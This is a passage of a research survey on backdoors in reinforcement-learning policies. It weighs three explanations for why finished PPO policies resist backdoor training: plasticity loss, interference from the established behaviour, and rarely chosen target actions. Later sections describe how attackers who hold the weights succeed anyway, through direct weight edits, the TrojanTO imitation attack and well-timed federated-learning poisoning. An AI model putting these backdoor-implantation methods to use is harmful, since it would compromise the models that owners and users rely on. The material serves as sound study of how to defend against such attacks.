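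However, saturation can't be the whole explanation, because a network can lose plasticity without any dead or saturated units. Lyle and colleagues found this loss in networks with "leaky" ReLU units, which always pass some gradient. They also described units that respond to every input but have become almost linear, so they no longer help the network represent complicated functions. In a policy with 64 units per hidden layer, losing even a few useful ones could matter.

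### Larger weights and smaller effective steps

Weights tend to grow during training, and the same update then makes less difference. A step of 0.1 changes a weight of 1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 1%. For networks whose output does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same number, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this as an effective learning rate:

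$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} \ \text{for gradient descent}, \qquad \tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \ \text{for Adam}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. Doubling the weights cuts the effective rate to a quarter for gradient descent and to a half for Adam. The formulas are only a rough guide for plain tanh networks, whose output does change when the weights are scaled. Still, they show how a finished policy could learn more slowly than a new one at the same nominal learning rate.

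Grokking, the term in the title, is when a network memorises its training data quickly but learns the general rule much later. In one of the paper's experiments, small networks similar to language models were trained on a fifth of the possible sums in addition modulo 117. Nearly all of them fitted those sums almost perfectly within about a thousand steps, but could take far longer to get the others right. To generalise, a network has to replace its internal features, not just change how it combines them. Lyle and colleagues argue that a warm-started network must go through the same process to overwrite features from its earlier training, and that the process stalls when the effective learning rate has fallen too low.

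They tested this by holding the weights at their original size and raising the learning rate again partway through training. This could set off grokking on demand, and also improved generalisation in warm-started classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents. The result fits Berariu and colleagues' finding that a higher learning rate closes much of the gap. For backdoors, this suggests that a finished policy may have too low an effective learning rate to build a new feature for the trigger, though it can still make small adjustments to its ordinary behaviour.

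The evidence for weight growth as a general explanation is mixed. In the PPO experiments by Dohare and colleagues, weights grew steadily as performance collapsed, and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduced the damage. In Liu and Mou's tests, the small digit-memorising network failed as quickly with the same kind of penalty as without it, although the penalty worked well on a larger residual network. Keeping weights small evidently helps only when no other problem has already developed.

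### Loss of variety among the units

A hidden layer is most useful when its units carry different information. Researchers measure this by recording the layer's outputs on many inputs as a matrix and calculating its singular values, $\sigma_k$, which show how strongly the outputs vary along each independent direction. Dohare and colleagues use the effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

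If four directions are equally strong, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer behaves almost as if it had a single unit.

Training on one task favours such compressed representations, which may work well for that task but are a bad starting point for one that depends on the discarded information. This is a plausible mechanism for the *UNIDOOR* explanation, because a policy that has never needed to react to an unusual value in one sensor may have no direction in its hidden layers that represents that value.

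Effective rank fell as networks lost plasticity in the scrambled-digit experiments, but two of the remedies that worked best there, L2 regularisation and "shrink and perturb", left networks with a lower effective rank than ordinary training did. Shrink and perturb, a method from Ash and Adams, scales all the weights down and adds a little random noise. A low rank may limit what a network can learn quickly, but these networks still learned later tasks better than those trained the ordinary way.

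### Sharper curvature

Curvature offers a more general explanation. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, measures how sharply the loss bends in its steepest direction. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent is stable only if

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

If $\lambda_{\max}$ rises from 20 to 200, the largest safe learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Training would overshoot at the old rate, but lowering it to 0.01 would make the network learn very slowly along the flatter directions.

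*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* reports a controlled test of whether training itself causes this sharpening. Clare Lyle and colleagues started two copies of a network from the same random weights. They trained one by gradient descent on a changing objective and moved the other in random directions, with steps of the same size. They then measured the curvature of the loss on a new task, which was to change the network's outputs by random amounts. Curvature grew in both copies, but its largest values grew much faster in the trained one. In that copy, updates that improved performance on some inputs also began to worsen it on others.

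In the same study, networks that lost plasticity learned more slowly but did not get stuck at a high error. If finished policies are also only slower to learn, a longer backdoor attack would succeed.

Liu and Mou's results agree with the curvature account, since gradual changes of task kept $\lambda_{\max}$ low as well as preserving plasticity. A theoretical paper from the same year connects curvature to the other mechanisms. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, measure how far a weight matrix $W$ is from preserving lengths and angles:

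$$\mathrm{DfI}(W) = \lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2$$

"DfI" stands for deviation from isometry, which is zero when the columns of $W$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Han and colleagues proved that a small deviation puts an upper limit on curvature and a lower limit on effective rank, and keeps units about equally active. For instance, if the square root of DfI is 0.5, each unit's average activity must lie between 0.58 and 1.73 times the average for its layer.

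These guarantees apply to well-conditioned weights and do not show that a network with a large deviation must learn badly. The results on curvature and activity also assume ReLU-like units, so they do not carry over directly to the tanh policies in the backdoor studies. Lyle and colleagues tried to fix curvature directly, using a penalty on steep gradients and an optimiser that takes account of curvature, but neither consistently beat simpler remedies.

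### Several causes acting together

Since each mechanism has exceptions, *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested the simpler ones in the same experiment. Clare Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents with deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action. The agents earned rewards for labelling images correctly, and the reward rules, network types and optimisers varied between agents. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers copied each network and measured how well the copy could learn ten random functions in 2,000 updates.

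They reasoned that a true cause should have a consistent relationship with plasticity, but none of the four properties they plotted did. Weight size, the rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the share of inactive units were each associated with better plasticity in one setting and worse in another. For example, large weights went with greater plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images and slightly less on handwritten digits.

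This rules out using any one of these numbers as a general gauge of plasticity, but a property can fail the test and still contribute to the loss. In their later paper, Lyle and colleagues explain that growing weights can saturate a network's units, which then pass back no gradient, so the weights stop growing. The most badly damaged networks may therefore have smaller weights than moderately damaged ones. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse while leaving the number of dead units, weight size and effective rank about the same, so the list of causes is incomplete.

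In the 2024 account, several mechanisms operate independently, so blocking one does not stop the others. Lyle and colleagues added large target values as a further cause. They trained networks to predict random numbers plus a large constant. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new numbers, even though the first task never changed. Combining L2 regularisation with layer normalisation, which keeps the inputs to each layer's units on a standard scale, prevented most of the loss of learning ability across a range of image tasks. However, Dohare and colleagues found that a related normalisation method helped at first but later made the decline steeper.

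The different causes led to similar damage. Lyle and colleagues compared the gradient of the network's output $f$ on pairs of inputs:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

This number measures how much an update on $x$ also changes the output on $x'$. In networks that had lost plasticity, the gradients had become too alike across many inputs. That would make a backdoor especially hard to learn, because a triggered input may differ from an ordinary one in a single sensor reading. If $K$ is 99% as large between the two inputs as it is for the triggered input with itself, an update that raises the output by 0.10 on the triggered input raises it by about 0.099 on the ordinary one. The policy can then hardly learn the backdoor without disturbing its normal behaviour. This is probably the best argument for the *UNIDOOR* explanation, because it explains why backdoors in particular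 are hard to learn. No result here shows that finished policies have gradients like this.

A newer theory, developed for language models, suggests how to tell a damaged network from one that merely needs stronger training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) treats a new ability as something that forms at available sites in the network, at a rate

$$G \propto N\,\sigma(c)$$

where $N$ is the number of sites, $c$ is the strength of the training signal and $\sigma$ is a function that increases with $c$. The ability appears only if it forms faster than other training destroys it. When the signal is too weak, strengthening it helps. When no sites remain, $G$ is zero however strong the signal is.

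A matching experiment for backdoors would vary the share of corrupted experience and test whether finished policies catch up with new ones when the share is larger. Catching up would not show that plasticity was intact, because a larger share would also help the new behaviour overcome interference from the old one. The Bipedal Walker results already count against a complete loss of sites, since some finished policies learned the backdoor perfectly.

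### One task instead of many

The main weakness of this explanation is that the policies in the backdoor studies had learned only one task. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss builds up over many tasks and may not occur over a few, where earlier learning usually helps. A backdoor is at most a second task, so from the classification experiments alone one would expect a small loss or even a benefit, rather than a fall in attack success from about 0.6 to 0.2.

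In reinforcement learning, the data and targets shift even within one task. Dohare and colleagues ran PPO on the ant robot for 50 million steps with constant friction. Performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant. They saw similar declines on Hopper and on a two-legged walker.

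Those runs were far longer than usual, though, as such experiments normally stop at about three million steps, around when the ant's performance peaked. The policies in the backdoor studies still performed their tasks well when the attacks began. These policies might have lost plasticity before their scores showed it, since a policy that already performs well has little left to learn, but we can't tell from the long PPO runs whether they had. Dohare and colleagues also attribute the collapse partly to forgetting.

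There is some evidence of plasticity loss in runs of ordinary length. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC for one million steps on single tasks and found that plasticity fell most very early in training. In the deep Q-learning experiments, networks lost plasticity even when their actions had no influence on which images they saw, so moving targets alone can be enough to cause the loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that plasticity loss begins earlier in smaller networks, so it may begin early in the backdoor policies, which are very small.

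But these single-task results come from critics, the networks that estimate values, and a backdoor has to change the policy, the network that chooses actions. A critic's targets often grow as the agent improves, which is one known cause of damage to a network's ability to learn. PPO trains its policy on advantages, which are relative scores and so tend to stay centred near zero. A finished agent's policy could therefore still learn well even if its critic is damaged.

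Researchers could check this without using a backdoor at all. Bordne and Biedenkapp measure plasticity by asking a network to shift its current outputs by random amounts, and recording how much of the initial error it removes in a fixed number of updates:

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

A network that cuts its error from 0.50 to 0.10 scores 0.8. The same test on new and finished Bipedal Walker policies would involve no exploration or rewards. If both scored about the same, a general loss of plasticity probably didn't cause the backdoor to fail in four of the six finished policies.

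## Second view: the established behaviour competes with the new one

A finished policy could do well on that test and still resist a backdoor, because the test measures only whether the network can change its outputs. To acquire a backdoor, the policy must learn a new behaviour while keeping its existing skill. On this view, the network can learn as well as ever, but its old behaviour interferes with learning the new one. The weights that need to change may already support the old behaviour, or the old behaviour may make the target action so rare that the policy hardly ever learns from taking it.

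### Building beside an existing skill

In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues describe the difference between new and finished policies in terms of pathways, which are sets of connected weights that together produce a behaviour. In a network that starts from random weights, the pathways for the ordinary task and the backdoor form at the same time and adjust to each other. In a finished policy, the ordinary pathways already exist, so training has to build the backdoor's pathway from weights that they use.

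They offered this account to explain why plasticity interventions affect finished policies more than new ones. They also mix it with plasticity loss, arguing that the larger weights of a finished policy make it less flexible and so intensify the competition. But even a fully adaptable network would face this competition if it had to keep one behaviour while learning another that needed the same weights.

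Ma and colleagues' findings about the inside of the networks only partly fit this account. Backdoor training enlarged a small number of weights, and the units most strongly tied to the backdoor had little to do with the ordinary task. They concluded that a backdoor needs few parameters and can re-form quickly after a disruption. If so, it is not obvious why a backdoor would have to displace much of the established behaviour.

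There is better evidence that the two behaviours trade off against each other. Ma and colleagues found in *UNIDOOR* that larger rewards for the backdoor raised the attack success rate and lowered benign performance. Across 13 scenarios with a single backdoor, a method that gave a large fixed bonus averaged 0.736 for attack success and 0.754 for benign performance. A method that gave a bonus only as large as the smallest positive reward in the ordinary task averaged 0.298 and 0.984. However, these were new policies, and a large bonus may destabilise training whether or not the behaviours need the same weights.

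Another result from the same study is evidence against competition in new policies. Ma and colleagues expected the backdoor, as the simpler task, to crowd out the ordinary one early in training, so their method delays the backdoor until the policy has made some progress. When they removed the delay, benign performance rose in two of the three groups of tasks and did not fall in the third.

Some results for finished policies support this view, and others count against it. On physics control, the policies kept their ordinary skill and the backdoor mostly failed, as one would expect if the old behaviour blocked the new one. On Half Cheetah, the TrojDRL attack cut benign performance to 0.340 and still had an attack success rate of 0.000, although the same method averaged 0.974 on new policies for the robot tasks. If the old behaviour were the only obstacle, damaging it that badly should have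 allowed the policy to learn the new one.

### Interference between gradients

Researchers usually measure competition of this kind by comparing gradients. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the weights improves it fastest. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, define the interference between two objectives as the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

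$$\rho = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

When the cosine similarity is 1, the gradients point the same way, so improving one behaviour improves the other. At −1 they point in opposite directions. At 0 they are at right angles, or orthogonal, so a small step along one leaves the other behaviour unchanged.

Schaul and colleagues worked this out for a tiny policy with two possible situations, each with a different correct action. The policy has one adjustable number for each situation and a third, shared number that makes the first action more likely in both. The gradients for the two situations point along (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), because they push the shared number in opposite directions. These two vectors have a dot product of −1 and each has length √2, so the cosine of the angle between the gradients is always −0.5.

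Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, and write $v_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $v_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. The first behaviour then improves at the rate

$$v_1\,(2v_1 - v_2)$$

Inside the brackets, $2v_1$ comes from the behaviour's own gradient and $v_2$ from the interference. Suppose $J_1$ is 0.05. When the other behaviour is half learned ($J_2$ = 0.5), the rate is about −0.007, so the first behaviour gets worse. When $J_2$ reaches 0.99, the interference has almost gone and the rate is about +0.004. This is still very slow, about 30 times slower than it would be with $J_1$ at 0.5.

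A finished policy at the start of a backdoor attack is in much the same position, with one behaviour complete and the other almost absent. In this model, direct interference is strongest while a policy is still learning both behaviours, as a new policy is. The finished policy learns slowly mainly because it seldom takes the right action. When Schaul and colleagues trained the tiny policy directly on the correct actions, the cosine was still −0.5, but the long plateaus disappeared.

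### Whether orthogonal gradients can compete

Backdoor gradients seem to be nearly orthogonal to ordinary ones. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues compared the gradients of a policy's loss on 64 states, one of which contained the trigger. Without any plasticity intervention, the cosines between the triggered state's gradient and the others were near zero. With spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input, these cosines approached 1, so the measure can detect overlap when it exists.

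Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar tendency in image classifiers for most of the attacks they studied. They took it to mean that a backdoor interferes very little with performance on clean images. However, they count an angle of about 70° (a cosine of 0.34) as orthogonal, which is a loose standard. For one well-known attack, the angle was 72° after ten passes through the data and 79° at the end of training.

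At face value, orthogonal gradients on triggered and ordinary inputs are evidence against competition, because learning the backdoor would not change ordinary behaviour. They also count against the idea that finished policies resist backdoors because these gradients have become too alike. But the reinforcement-learning result is a single illustrative case, and training itself may have separated the gradients if the backdoor had already formed when the researchers measured them.

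Very small cosines can also add up. For example, a batch of 1,000 records might contain four corrupted ones whose gradients all point the same way. If all 1,000 gradients have the same length, the 996 ordinary ones cancel the backdoor's push when each has a cosine of just −0.004 with the backdoor direction. With larger rewards for the backdoor, the cosines would have to be more negative to cancel it, but a plot of cosines "near zero" could easily hide an effect of this size.

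In a fully trained policy, the gradients from the ordinary task largely cancel one another because there is little left to improve. They reinforce one another only when the backdoor disturbs the ordinary behaviour, and then they pull the weights back. This tendency is related to what researchers call elasticity in language models. The cosine between the ordinary and backdoor gradients, measured at one moment, can miss this reaction, so orthogonality makes competition less likely but doesn't rule it out.

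Ma and colleagues also tried to reduce conflict more directly, by choosing the trigger so that the backdoor's updates clashed less with ordinary ones. On finished physics-control policies, this raised the BadRL attack's success rate only from 0.277 to 0.326, and on classic control the rate fell from 0.698 to 0.667. If clashing updates were the main obstacle, the gain would probably have been larger, but the spread on physics control was 0.462, so the comparison is too noisy to tell whether they are.

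Competition and plasticity loss may partly overlap. In the curvature experiment in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, gradient descent itself produced negative cosines between inputs, so ordinary training may create some of the interference that makes a later behaviour harder to learn.

### Rarely chosen actions

Even without interference, a finished policy may learn a backdoor slowly because it almost never takes the target action. A policy with discrete actions usually computes a score, or logit, for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient for each logit as the action's probability times its advantage, scaled by how often the policy visits the state.

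Suppose that in a triggered state the target action earns +1 and every other action earns −1. If the policy takes the target action with probability $p$, its average reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The target action's advantage is then $1 - (2p-1) = 2(1-p)$, and the expected gradient on its logit is

$$p \times 2(1-p) = 2p(1-p)$$

A new policy that chooses evenly among four actions has $p = 0.25$ and a gradient of 0.375. A finished policy that takes the target action once in a hundred times has a gradient of about 0.02, which is 19 times smaller, even if the two networks are equally able to learn. A given change in a logit also moves a small probability less. Counting only the target action's own logit, the finished policy's probability of taking that action initially rises about 360 times more slowly.

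This slowness can occur even in policies with no hidden units to saturate or die. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports simulations of problems with a single state, in which the policy is a list of logits. From a bad starting point, the policy stayed near a poor choice for about eight million iterations. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) notes that softmax policies can be slow to respond to changed rewards even with exact gradients.

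The problem can be worse when the other actions differ in value. According to *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), a mediocre action may then receive a larger update than the best one, and the best action's probability may fall. That can't happen on average in the +1/−1 example, because all the other actions are equally bad, but learning still starts slowly.

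Changing the update rule can remove much of the delay. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) adjust each update according to the action's advantage and how unlikely the action was. For single-state problems, they proved that in a limiting case the time to escape a poor choice grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio. A small network that classified handwritten digits also recovered faster from bad starting points under their rule. The starting policy could be the same under both rules, so the network alone does not explain the delay.

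Technically, a policy stuck in this way has lost plasticity under the definition that compares it with a fresh network. But it is stuck because it is too confident in its final choice, and making it act more randomly would fix this without any other repair.

The effect can be far stronger with continuous actions, where PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve around a preferred value. Suppose the target is 1 unit from the preferred value and the tolerance is 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an action hits the target about once in 90 tries. If training has reduced the standard deviation to 0.2, the chance falls to about one in a million. With several joints, all of them must be close to their targets at once.

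### What PPO changes

The formula above describes a plain policy gradient. Many PPO programs also normalise the advantages, by subtracting their average over a batch and dividing by their standard deviation. If the batch contained only triggered states, the standard deviation would be $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the gradient would become

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

That gives 0.43 for $p = 0.25$ and 0.10 for $p = 0.01$, so the gap would shrink from nineteenfold to about fourfold. But in the backdoor experiments, corrupted records make up a tiny share of each batch, so the ordinary records largely determine the standard deviation. Normalisation therefore rescales the backdoor's gradient but does little to compensate for the rarity of the target action. The rescaling could still favour either kind of policy, depending on how widely the policy's ordinary advantages vary.

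PPO's clip has no effect on the first step of an update, when the new and old probabilities are equal. On later steps, it limits the change in an action's probability in proportion to the old probability, so a rare action becomes more likely only slowly, even after the policy has sampled it.

### How much rare target actions matter in practice

The size of the effect is clearest in the *UNIDOOR* test that left the target action out of the corrupted records. The table gives the harmonic mean of benign performance and attack success.

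| Environments | With target actions supplied | Without | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 0.895 | 0.870 | 2.5 |
| Multi-agent games | 0.589 | 0.104 | 48.5 |
| Simulated robots | 0.872 | 0.450 | 42.2 |

The multi-agent games and robots all have continuous actions with several dimensions, which are the least likely to match by chance. In relative terms, the score fell by 82% in the games and 48% on the robots. Part of the robots' decline came from benign performance, which dropped from 0.897 to 0.778, but most of it came from the backdoor.

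The small effect in Gym is harder to interpret. Two of its six tasks, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker, also have continuous actions. If the score on Bipedal Walker alone had fallen by 40 points, the Gym average would have dropped by nearly 7. The difference may be because some target actions in those two tasks are the maximum torque or motor speed. Programs commonly reduce larger outputs to the limit, so a policy can reach the maximum by overshooting it.

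These attacks targeted new policies, so they can't show that rare target actions explain why finished policies resist. The comparison in *Angel or Demon* partly tests this explanation, because Ma and colleagues supplied target actions in every attack. The finished policies still resisted on the harder tasks.

Supplying the correct action removes much of the disadvantage of starting with a low probability. In the model studied by Schaul and colleagues, training directly on the correct action replaces a gradient proportional to $p(1-p)$ with one proportional to $1-p$, which is slightly larger for a rare action than for a common one. A failure to explore therefore cannot fully explain the results in *Angel or Demon*. Low starting probabilities may still have contributed, since PPO's clip limits how fast a supplied action can become more likely.

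### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training copies of the same finished policy on different things. One copy would learn to respond to a signal with a compatible action, which the policy already takes fairly often and which doesn't hurt its performance on its ordinary task. Another would learn to respond to the same signal with a conflicting action, which ordinary training has made rare because it hurts performance. A third would learn random targets, with no rewards and no old task to preserve. Researchers would train new networks in the same three ways for comparison.

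The researchers would need to test two further versions of the conflicting behaviour. In one, they would supply the target action. In the other, they would stop training on the ordinary task, so that its updates could not move the weights back. The table shows the result each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the resistance.

| What the finished policy learns | Lost ability to learn | Interference from the old behaviour | Target action too rare |
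|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible behaviour | Worse than a new network | Little difference | Little difference |
| Conflicting behaviour | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Conflicting behaviour, action supplied | Worse | Worse | Little difference |
| Conflicting behaviour, ordinary training stopped | Worse | Little difference | Worse |
| Random targets | Worse | Little difference | Little difference |

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* describes a suitable version of the random-target test. The targets vary sharply between similar inputs, so a network that could no longer tell a triggered state from an ordinary one should do badly. Clare Lyle and colleagues also centred the targets on each network's current average output, since the test would otherwise favour new networks, whose outputs start near zero.

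Neither backdoor study ran these tests. If a finished policy did worse on random targets, competition could still be adding to its resistance. Comparing its shortfalls on the compatible and conflicting behaviours would then roughly measure how much the old behaviour adds.

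## Third view: resistance does not stop someone who holds the weights

Lost plasticity, interference and rare target actions could all explain why a finished policy learns a backdoor slowly. But someone who holds the policy's weights can change them directly or retrain the network by a method that doesn't use rewards. On this view, the PPO experiments show resistance only to further training by reinforcement learning, and we can infer little from them about how hard the network is to alter by other means.

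### Editing the weights directly

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Sanyam Vyas and colleagues changed a small number of weights in finished PPO policies for six Atari games, without training data or further training. The edited policies took the target action 99–100% of the time when the trigger was on screen, and kept 85–100% of the original policies' performance when it was not. The table compares these results with those of TrojDRL and BadRL, two attacks that corrupt a policy's training.

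| Game | Attack success (%): TrojDRL | BadRL | Direct edit | Clean performance kept (%): TrojDRL | BadRL | Direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 27 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Qbert | 33 | 50 | 100 | 78 | 76 | 85 |
| Space Invaders | 27 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 79 | 100 |
| Seaquest | 99 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 92 | 87 |
| Beam Rider | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 94 |
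| Average | 64 | 90 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 94 |

Editing a finished policy therefore worked about as well as the better training-time attack in most games, and much better in Qbert. The comparison is not tightly controlled, though. The edited policies had trained with PPO for 10 million steps, while another attack in the same paper, which corrupts a component of the training software, used a different algorithm and 80 million steps. The results also lack a measure of spread.

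Control over one action was not always enough to ruin a policy's score. The trigger cut the edited policies' scores by 98–100% in four games, but by only 73% in Space Invaders and 76% in Beam Rider. BadRL cut scores more in both of those games, by 96% and 80% respectively.

An edit avoids most of the obstacles that further training meets. Saturated units don't matter if no gradient has to pass through them, and it doesn't matter how seldom the policy takes the target action if it isn't learning from its own actions. Competition with the old behaviour could still matter, because the edit takes over a small part of the network that the ordinary skill may have been using. Vyas and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting loss for a simple kind of policy:

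$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return without the trigger, $\pi$ is the original policy, $\pi'$ is the edited policy, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $B$ measures how strongly the policy's output depended on the part the edit takes over, $\sigma$ is the spread of the policy's actions, and $\delta$ measures how much the edit changes the transitions between states.

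The limit is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no two policies can differ by more than 100 in expected return. The formula then gives a limit below 100 only when $B$ is less than half of $\sigma$, even if $\delta$ is zero. The proof is for fully connected networks with continuous actions, and Vyas and colleagues have not extended it to the convolutional layers that policies normally use to process images. The evidence that edits preserve ordinary skill in Atari is therefore experimental.

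The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. Vyas and colleagues build on *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022), which showed that an attacker can backdoor a pretrained network by modifying its weights directly.

The Atari experiments don't show whether the same policies would have resisted further training. In *Angel or Demon*, resistance appeared in physics control and robotic tasks, and Vyas and colleagues tested neither. The most informative experiment would be to edit the finished Bipedal Walker policies that failed to learn the backdoor. If the edits worked, their resistance to training would not stop someone who holds the weights.

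### Further training without rewards

Changing the training method may also be enough. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in trajectory-optimisation models that were already trained. These models treat control as sequence prediction. They predict the next action from the recent states and actions and the return that the user still wants. They learn by copying recorded behaviour rather than by trial and error.

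The attack used ten recorded episodes, about 0.3% of the average dataset. Across three model designs, six tasks and three target actions, its success rate averaged 0.719, and the models kept 0.914 of their ordinary performance. An older attack that poisoned 10% of the data had an average success rate of 0.369, and the models kept an average of 0.792 of their ordinary performance.

On Half Cheetah, the attack success rate was between 0.967 and 1.000 for all three designs. TrojDRL had scored 0.000 on finished PPO policies for the same robot. This contrast is suggestive, but the two studies differ in more than the training method. Dai and colleagues attacked a different kind of network, activated the trigger at only one step per episode, and fitted the trigger to the model. When they stopped adjusting the trigger and the model alternately, average attack success fell to 0.507.

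The training objective may explain part of the contrast. To teach the target action $a^\dagger$, the attack reduces the squared error between it and the model's action $a$:

$$L = (a - a^\dagger)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{da} = 2(a - a^\dagger)$$

The gradient is 2 when the model's action is 1 unit from the target and 0.2 when it is 0.1 units away, so it is largest when the established behaviour is furthest from the target. A plain policy gradient, by contrast, pushes only weakly towards rare actions. As expected, changing the rewards for the target action made almost no difference to the trajectory-optimisation models.

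Some backdoors were still hard to implant. On Hopper, the success rate ranged from 0.362 to 0.931 depending on the model design. Dai and colleagues did not put the same backdoors into new models under matched conditions, so their results don't measure how much resistance remained. The results do show that a finished model can acquire a backdoor from very little data, which is enough for an attacker.

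### The timing of attacks in federated learning

Federated learning offers evidence about when in training a model is most vulnerable. In this arrangement, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data. A server combines their changes:

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (L_i - G_t)$$

$G_t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $L_i$ is the copy returned by participant $i$, $n$ is the total number of participants and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. A malicious participant can try to insert a backdoor into the shared model through the copy it returns.

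In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues found that one malicious participant could backdoor the shared model in a single round. The model's accuracy on the backdoor jumped to nearly 100% and then gradually fell, while its accuracy on the main task was unaffected. The attacker submitted altered weights that dominated the average. When it only poisoned its training data, it failed to introduce the backdoor in a single round. The model's resistance was therefore a much smaller obstacle for an attacker who could control the weights.

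Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted one word-prediction backdoor at different points in training. The backdoor soon disappeared if they inserted it in the very early rounds, but tended to last a long time if they inserted it after about 1,000 rounds, when the model was converging. Their explanation was that early in training, honest participants' updates push the model towards the same common patterns, so they add up and overwrite the backdoor. Later updates reflect quirks of each participant's data and mostly cancel out. For example, 100 updates of equal size add up to 100 times the size of one update if they all point in the same direction, but typically to only about 10 times if their directions are random.

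This result is about how long a backdoor lasts, not how easily a model learns it. A later paper, *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026), also suggests a simpler reason to attack late. It models a backdoor's success rate as shrinking by some proportion with each honest training step. If each step removes 1% of what remains, the backdoor keeps about 90% of its original success rate after 10 steps and 37% after 100. An attacker who acts just before training ends leaves fewer honest steps to weaken the backdoor, even if the model is no easier to alter by then.

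Other studies have found that waiting helps an attacker, but only up to a point. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments with deliberately mislabelled data in which late poisoning was significantly more effective than early poisoning. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) found that when attackers poisoned the first 120 rounds and then left, later clean training undid the damage. But attackers who started too late also did poorly, because they had too few rounds to influence the model.

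*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) gives the most direct comparison of starting points for poisoning, from round 1 to round 450. The attack worked best when poisoning began around rounds 100–200, when the model had nearly converged, and less well when it began later. This resembles the *UNIDOOR* finding that finished networks are harder to backdoor. However, a later start also left fewer rounds for poisoning, so the decline may have nothing to do with the network's state. In *SPA* (2025), which fits its backdoor to the features the model already uses, attacks at rounds 2000–2010 and 2090–2100 worked about equally well. These rounds are too close together to show how timing matters over a whole training run.

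Converged models can acquire backdoors through ordinary participation in training. In *Neurotoxin* (2022), a standard attack on a word-prediction model needed about 40 rounds of participation to reach full accuracy on its triggers. But attacking late did not make the backdoors permanent. In one set of experiments where the attack began at round 1,800, the standard backdoors fell below 50% accuracy within 32 to 78 rounds of the attacker leaving.

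*BackFed* (2025) compared several attacks on models that had already converged, with the attacker controlling 10% of participants for 300 rounds. On CIFAR-10 images, a fixed trigger pattern averaged 58% success near the end of the attack, and two attacks that fitted the trigger to the model reached 97% and 100%. On handwritten characters, success ranged from 0.2% to 98% across attacks. Success evidently depends heavily on the choice of attack, but *BackFed* did not run the same attacks on new models, so its results can't show whether convergence made the attacks harder.

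*BackFed* also found that one of the fitted triggers achieved up to 60% success on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning, by exploiting a weakness the model already had. Dai and colleagues fitted their triggers too, so some of the success in *TrojanTO* may have the same cause. Testing the final trigger on a clean model would show how much of that success came from the attack's changes to the model.

### A ceiling on the attacker's cost

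Even if every finished policy strongly resisted alteration, there would be a limit to how much this could cost an attacker who can afford the original training. Such an attacker can discard the finished policy, train a new one from random weights with the backdoor included, and publish that instead. If $E$ is the cost of a successful edit, $F$ the cost of successful further training and $S$ the cost of successful training from scratch, then

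$$\text{attacker's cost} = \min(E, F, S) \le S$$

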